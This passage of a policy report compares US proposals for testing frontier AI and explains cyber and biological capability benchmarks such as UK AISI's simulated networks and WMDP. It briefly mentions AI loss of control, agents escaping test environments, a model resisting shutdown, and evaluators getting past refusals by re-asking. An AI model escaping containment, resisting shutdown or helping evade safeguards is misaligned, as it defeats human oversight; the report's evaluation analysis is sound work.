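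S. 2938, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to disclose information about a system before deploying it, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favourable review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risk from AI. This duty would apply whatever the model's score, so the department would see weak results as well as strong ones. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September.

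The Future of AI Innovation Act would require much less of developers, and poor benchmark results would not create any new obligation for them. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2026. It would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and performance benchmarks and set up testbeds (shared facilities for trying out AI systems) that draw on the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The bill also calls for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats and would make it easier to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

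The CAISI bill, which was split off from the Great American AI Act draft and approved by a House committee in June, would also give the center a basis in law. This would make it harder for an administration to dissolve the center or leave it idle, but would not by itself make any test compulsory. Bills of this kind could still be a useful first step, since a regulator can't base requirements on benchmarks that don't exist. The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the Senate bill by voice vote in 2024, which suggests that voluntary benchmarks are much easier to agree on than mandatory ones.

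Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed testing led by NIST. The U.S. Senate bill text he released in July 2026 would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for tests before public release. It defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition would cover a small model with dangerous skills. But a developer would need to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and would also have to consider how others might modify it. Adding a low compute threshold to the definition would spare most developers this work.

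Crowell & Moring calls Warner's proposed testing law the SAFE AI Act, which is also the name of a separate House outline by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer. Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. All three senators are Democrats, so the bill began without Republican support, unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

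Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, goes well beyond her February bill. NIST would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments among the risks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the framework as six principles to guide legislation. A bill would still have to specify what happens when a model fails and which official would hold it back.

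A ban can also depend on tests. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring. Larkspur's 62 break-ins would be evidence of the first ability, but so would a much lower score, so enforcement would need a threshold that separates a superintelligence from an ordinary skilled hacker. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, with no test result required, but it doesn't use tests to prevent the harm.

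### The Senate talks on a duty of care

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors never became a public bill. In September the Republican leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. An aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

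Under a duty of care, a benchmark would serve as evidence. A developer that had run the government's cyber test and restricted access after a high score could argue that it had acted reasonably, while one that had skipped the test would find that harder to argue. The law could adapt as tests improve, but a company couldn't be sure in advance that a given score and set of safeguards would satisfy the duty.

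The negotiators also discussed involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026) also reported, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that companies could challenge such a decision in court and that the draft would have displaced some state laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a bill as early as mid-September. By 29 September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the midterm elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In November Cruz still hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

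### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. The tests would cover a model's abilities, how well its safeguards work and the risk that remains in the system as customers would use it. The blueprint lists cyber and CBRN threats, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to go ahead with the release.

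CAISI would have to finish testing within a time limit set in law. If it ran out of time for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the company could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays caused by a slow agency. But it would also let a future Congress weaken the law by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything. A developer could also leave CAISI less time for testing by handing over its model late, unless the time limit started only when the testers had full access.

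The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided evaluation would lose any government customers it had. The rule requires only that the evaluation take place. It would not exclude a model with an alarming result, because the blueprint sets no score at which agencies must stop using a model.

OpenAI's proposal would require only developers above certain capability thresholds to undergo the periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. For recursive self-improvement, CAISI would develop the benchmarks and indicators, and the assessors would use CAISI's methods to check companies' measurements. Results would be easier to compare than under the FRONTIER Act, in which each assessor proposes its own methods.

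### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and that also meet a revenue or research spending threshold. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later. Developers would test their own models and publish a risk report every six months. They would also engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to their most capable models and publish a review of the report.

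Anthropic's proposal would require developers to test for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen those dangers. The list doesn't include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it chose risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible with frontier AI in the near term, and that it expects the list to change. Biological weapons arguably fit those criteria best, because an infection can spread far beyond the people first exposed. But a chemical attack can kill more than 50 people, and developers wouldn't have to test whether their models could help with one.

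The same gap appears in the draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts's list of the draft's grounds for stopping a model includes biological weapons but no other CBRN weapons. If Larkspur gave substantial help with a nerve agent, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model when the risk was imminent, but Anthropic's draft would not let the Secretary ask a court to suspend it.

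Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. No other federal agency could order a developer to stop. The administration had recently used other powers to restrict Anthropic's own models, so the company has a direct interest in this limit, although any developer would benefit from it. Requiring a judge's approval protects against political orders, but the government would have to win in court before it could stop a dangerous release, rather than order the stop first and defend it afterwards.

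The June framework had set out a wider choice of enforcement methods. Under one option, the agency could act only in specified cases, such as when a report was missing, an evaluator was unqualified, or the developer or evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If CAISI's tests showed a serious danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not issue an order on that result alone, however good the federal benchmark was.

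### One federal benchmark or competing private methods

People who want the government to write the tests often say they distrust technology companies to do it. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" and asked for binding standards set by government, with mandatory independent evaluations. They want these standards to be a minimum that states remain free to exceed.

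A common test would also treat companies alike. Anthropic wants regulators to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, which is difficult if one assessor measures network break-ins and another measures software flaws. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could end suddenly and without explanation, and they asked for a public framework in law. Their argument supports a single federal standard only if companies and their customers can see the rules, which they can't under the current classified process.

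The argument from classified knowledge is strongest for weapons. OpenAI wants national security agencies to provide CAISI with staff, data on cyber and CBRN threats, and access to classified computers. A private assessor could hire former employees of those agencies, but they couldn't put classified information in a company's test without permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialized organization, but the bill gives neither a right to classified material.

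Supporters of private methods emphasize speed and variety. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and would let developers use other testers alongside CAISI. The FRONTIER Act applies this reasoning to benchmarks. Its regulations must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule. But an IVO's benchmarks are in its own plan, so it could replace outdated tasks without waiting for a new regulation. Several assessors using different tests are also more likely to notice an ability that a single federal benchmark omits.

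The advantage in speed is smaller than it looks, because a government test does not have to be a regulation. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May without issuing a rule. A law could fix the procedure for updating the benchmark and let technical staff choose the tasks. Changing the score that triggers a duty would take longer, since companies would expect a chance to object. IVOs might also face delays if the Under Secretary insisted on reviewing every important change to their plans.

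Competition among IVOs could reward leniency, because very large developers would choose their own. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that an IVO will lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO could go years without being exposed. IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may encourage organizations to enter the market but removes another reason to be careful.

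The FRONTIER Act already allows the two approaches to be combined. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include a common federal test for cyber and CBRN, which would keep scores comparable in the fields where the government knows most. IVOs would add their own methods and judge the developer's safeguards and management, where a fixed list of tasks is less useful. But the bill doesn't require a common test, so an Under Secretary who lacked the money or staff to build one could license IVOs indefinitely.

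### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. They would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster and eleven to override a presidential veto. In September President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. A testing law therefore needs considerable Republican support, so the contacts between Cruz and the Democrats may matter more than the size of the new majority.

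Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Hickenlooper, her co-sponsor on the February bill, lists robust third-party evaluation among his priorities and wants a select committee on AI. Cruz opposes moving AI out of the existing committees. In the House, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. The proposals that could shape a new bill compare as follows.

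| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Main risks | What a result triggers | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors, with federal review of their plans | CBRN and cyber weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | Recommended corrections, or referral to the Secretary if the risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of a final order |
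| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | Chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats | No duty for developers | Nobody |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme | National security and public safety, among others | Disclosure is due whatever the result | Developers may not deploy before disclosing |
| Warner's July text | Process led by NIST | Serious risks to security, the economy, health or safety | High ability brings a model within the law | No official named |
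| Cantwell's framework | NIST sets standards; government and independent experts test | Cyber, chemical and biological threats, loss of control | Auditors check federal safeguards before release | No official named |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Government auditors | The gravest risks from AI models | Evidence of whether precautions are reasonable | Government, with a role for federal courts |
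| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, self-improvement | Recommendations and a published response | Nobody; the developer decides |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Developers, with review by outside evaluators | Biological and cyber threats, loss of control, automated AI research | Published review, or a report to Commerce if the risk is imminent | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

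## How cyber capability is measured

The bills mostly leave the content of a cyber test to whoever would write it, but a model's score depends heavily on the kind of test. The four main kinds are knowledge questions, isolated hacking challenges, searches for flaws in real software, and attacks on simulated networks. Tests that more closely resemble a real attack take more work to build. Much of the public evidence comes from UK AISI, which has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023.

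### Knowledge questions

In a knowledge test, the model answers written questions, often multiple-choice, without a computer to work on. It might be asked which of four server settings would expose customer records. A program checks the answers against a key, and the score is the share the model gets right. An agency can run thousands of these questions in an afternoon.

A score on a question-and-answer test doesn't show whether a model can carry out cyber tasks. A model may correctly explain how a certain kind of flaw arises, then fail to find one in 50,000 lines of code or give up when its first command returns an error. A low score can also understate what a model can do, because a model with a search engine can look up facts it doesn't remember. Questions were more useful when models could do little except chat. UK AISI started with chat-based tests and moved on to tasks that require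 action, as it recounts in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### Isolated hacking challenges

In a hacking challenge, such as those in CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model gets ordinary security tools and access to a single target, for example a small website or program. It succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string.

UK AISI sorts its suite of 96 narrow tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten.

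No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level. In results UK AISI published after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Today. The difference was within the margin of error. All the leading models had by then solved every basic task, so only the harder tasks still showed differences between them. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. UK AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours.

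These challenges leave out much of an attacker's job. The model is told that a flaw exists and which machine has it. A real attacker must choose among many machines, most of which may have no useful flaw, and then combine dozens of actions without losing track of the plan.

Refusals can also distort the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, and UK AISI got around this by asking again. Counting each refusal as a failure would have understated what a persistent user could get from the model.

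### Flaws in real software

In a more realistic test, the testers give the model a real program or device with no planted flaw, and a security goal, such as gaining access that an ordinary user shouldn't have. The model succeeds if it finds a flaw and demonstrates an attack that exploits it. The testers can confirm this by running the attack on their own copy.

The testing company Irregular uses this approach in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

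| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at every level except Elite. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably match how difficult challenges are for a model. A regulator who set a threshold at "Hard" would be using a label that may reflect difficulty for people better than difficulty for models.

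On a separate Irregular suite of small, well-defined challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. That is an easier standard than an average success rate. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). Success at least once is a reasonable measure of danger if an attacker can retry easily, but the average is better if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

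Tests on real software leave out what happens after a model finds a flaw. A flaw in a program that millions of companies use matters far more than one in an obscure device, though each may count as one success. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the testers may not know whether the software contains a flaw that anyone could find.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines split across four subnets. The model starts inside it with no login credentials. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

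The model works in a loop of reasoning about the problem, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, far more than the model can take in at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work as it goes. UK AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts completed |
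|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. A reader who saw only Mythos Preview's overall average would have inferred steady improvement and missed the more important change, that the model could sometimes complete the whole attack.

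The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had earlier reported two completed attempts for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. The later Mythos Preview was a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, so a developer can substantially increase a model's cyber ability without renaming it. A law that required testing only when a company launched a new model would not cover such changes.

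UK AISI later ran two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same network. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. How far behind a model appears to be depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it, but on the isolated challenges it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was only five months older.

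When a model stalls partway through an attempt, the result doesn't show why. AISI points out that the model may lack the skill for a particular step, or may have the skill but be unable to keep a long plan going. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

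At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who could afford only one expert for 20 hours could afford many attempts with a model, although the cheapest of the three was also the least successful.

The Last Ones tests models against a weak target. Its builders put in the flaws that make the attack possible, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but not necessarily well-defended ones.

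### Zero Energy

UK AISI addressed part of this problem with Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any of its runs.

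The simulated company carries out sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models' task was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no hints. They worked by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. UK AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

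GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level of the company's cyber scale.

A configuration error made the test easier than UK AISI intended. The models were supposed to break in from outside, but they could reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the test will assess outside and inside starting positions separately. This result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one.

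Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. No current testing body could build a hundred networks of this quality, the number in the hypothetical test of Larkspur. A federal benchmark would more likely use many isolated challenges, which give a steadier score, and a few simulated networks to test whether a model can combine its skills.

### Time horizons

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and a percentage means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. The time-horizon method converts results into a more familiar unit, the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The model may take much more or less time.

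Testers first time human experts on a set of tasks, or estimate how long they would need. They then run the model on the same tasks and record its successes and failures. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI used to combine its nine benchmarks, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × ln t)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are fitted parameters. A larger a means a more able model, and a larger b means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. The method uses a logarithm because five extra minutes matter much more on a five-minute task than on a 500-minute one.

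Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of five task lengths. A curve with a = ln 64 and b = 1 fits the results closely.

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Chance on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 4 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 6% |

The curve crosses 50% at 64 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes, so these are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. The gap between them depends on b. Another model with the same 50% horizon but b = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only four minutes. A law that used time horizons would have to state the success rate as well as the task length, since a company could otherwise describe the same model as capable of either one-hour or quarter-hour tasks.

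A horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. For example, UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's narrow suite and the model could use 2.5 million tokens on each. The model may fail at some tasks that take a person five minutes and succeed at others that take several hours.

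### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

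The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When UK AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI calculated from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. The two organizations use different tasks, so the similar results make it less likely that the trend comes from the choice of tasks in one suite.

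Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but the suite could no longer measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without some failures, a logistic fit can't locate the point where success begins to drop, so horizons of 20 and 200 hours could fit the data almost equally well. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

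The human times are uncertain too. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest tasks. If experts would take six hours on a task listed at 12, the estimated time horizon of every model that solves it is too long. Such errors would affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time, unless the errors were worse for long tasks than for short ones.

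The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also lowers the results. It keeps old and new models comparable, and without it success rates were too high for UK AISI to calculate horizons. But an attacker can use more tokens. UK AISI allows 40 times as many on its simulated networks, and it found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets. The trend therefore shows the speed of progress reasonably well but understates the most that a well-funded attacker could do with a given model.

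### What the tests leave out

The most important omission is an active defender. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and cut off the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours, which might give an alert team ample time to respond. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable team.

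Simulated networks also differ from real ones, in ways that can make them easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own machines, while most organizations rely partly on cloud services. It lacked one of Windows's protective features, which didn't work well in the simulation. But it also lacked the forgotten accounts and outdated machines that build up in a real company and give an attacker more ways in. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

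UK AISI's network tests measure what a model does alone after someone has given it a target, tools and a connection. They don't show whether a beginner could do that setup or get past the safeguards, which the testers had switched off. A skilled attacker might achieve more than the score suggests by correcting the model whenever it went wrong. UK AISI didn't measure this uplift on Zero Energy. Doing so would have required a controlled trial with human attackers.

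### Why an attack score also measures defence

These tests mostly require finding a network's weaknesses, which a defender must also do before repairing them. A penetration tester hired by a company needs the same skills as an attacker. In Zero Energy, the models exploited a configuration error that the network's builders had not intended, and UK AISI can now correct it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to look for similar errors in their own research platform.

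A high score on a cyber benchmark can't alone show whether a model will do more harm than good. Some skills are more specific to attackers, and scoring them separately could help a regulator. Irregular, for instance, tests evasion as its own category. Evasion also has legitimate uses, since penetration testers try to avoid detection to check whether a client's alarms work, but far fewer defenders need it than need help finding flaws.

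The balance also depends on who gets the model first. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. UK AISI found that the open-weight models it tested trailed the best closed models in cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027. Once people can download such a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or check who uses it. A rule that restricts high-scoring models would make good use of the months before open models catch up only if it let defenders use the restricted models during that time.

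## How chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability is measured

Evaluators can measure cyber ability fairly directly by letting a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let a model help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, the test could kill people, and the result would depend on the person doing the laboratory work as well as on the model. Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are safe tasks that need some of the same knowledge or skill as the dangerous one. The usual proxies are written questions, troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, plans that experts grade, and controlled trials that compare how people perform with and without a model. Most of the public tests concern biology.

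### Multiple-choice questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote its 4,157 questions at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cover precursors to dangerous information and closely related topics, and the experts removed sensitive and export-controlled material. For example, a question might concern a general technique that a vaccine researcher also needs. The test is based on the assumption that a model that can answer questions about the surrounding facts can probably answer questions about the dangerous ones too.

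*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that WMDP has 3,668 questions, so there seems to be more than one version. A regulation that named the test would have to specify the version. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models on 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
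| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The chemistry test has about a third as many questions, so its margins are about twice as wide. Llama 4 Maverick's 3.2-point lead over gpt-oss-120b in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

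Three of these four models answer more than 80% of the biology questions correctly, although anyone can download all four and none is among the strongest of 2026. The more likely explanation is that the test measures something much easier than dangerous biological ability, since written questions have the same weakness here as in cyber. The alternative is that dangerous biological ability is already widespread.

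### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems virologists face in the laboratory, such as working out why a procedure failed. A harmless question in the same format might describe a culture of baker's yeast that stopped growing after it was moved to a new incubator, then list six statements about possible causes. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Six statements allow 64 combinations, so a random guess succeeds less than 2% of the time.

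*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts average 22.2% under this marking. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. But a model that scores 30% on VCT beats the average expert and still gets most of the questions wrong, so a law that referred to "expert level" would set a lower bar than the phrase suggests.

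### Laboratory work on a computer

Some newer tests give an agent the computer-based parts of laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) to test whether agents can do some of the practical steps in assembling viral DNA sequences. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists who had at least two years of coding experience. On well-documented procedures, frontier models consistently matched or beat the biologists.

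Models do less well when a task requires judgment about an unfinished experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave each agent the evidence available at the time, hid what the laboratory did next, and had the agent choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

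That result comes from a small company's preprint and rests on one run per task. The marking criteria also follow the laboratory's actual decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. OpenAI has built a larger test of a related skill, interpreting raw experimental data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces the test's 100 routine tasks and argues that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

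A laboratory can also test a model's ideas in physical experiments. Over several rounds of experiments, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine procedure for copying DNA. This shows whether the model's suggestions work, but not whether a beginner could carry them out.

### Plans and written answers from people

In a planning task, participants write out how they would reach a goal, and specialists grade the plan for accuracy and completeness. In 2024, OpenAI ran such a trial of GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 participants, PhD-level biologists scored an average of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders judged none of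 the plans fully workable. Models seem to have become more useful for planning, though the two trials used different tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 with technical training did the longer coding tasks. Participants used either several mid-2025 models or ordinary internet search, and those answering the written questions alternated between the two.

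| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large gain.

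The models often scored higher alone than when working with a beginner. On the molecular biology test, models alone reached 49.2%. A benchmark that tests only the model can therefore overstate how well a beginner would do with it. About 90% of the participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

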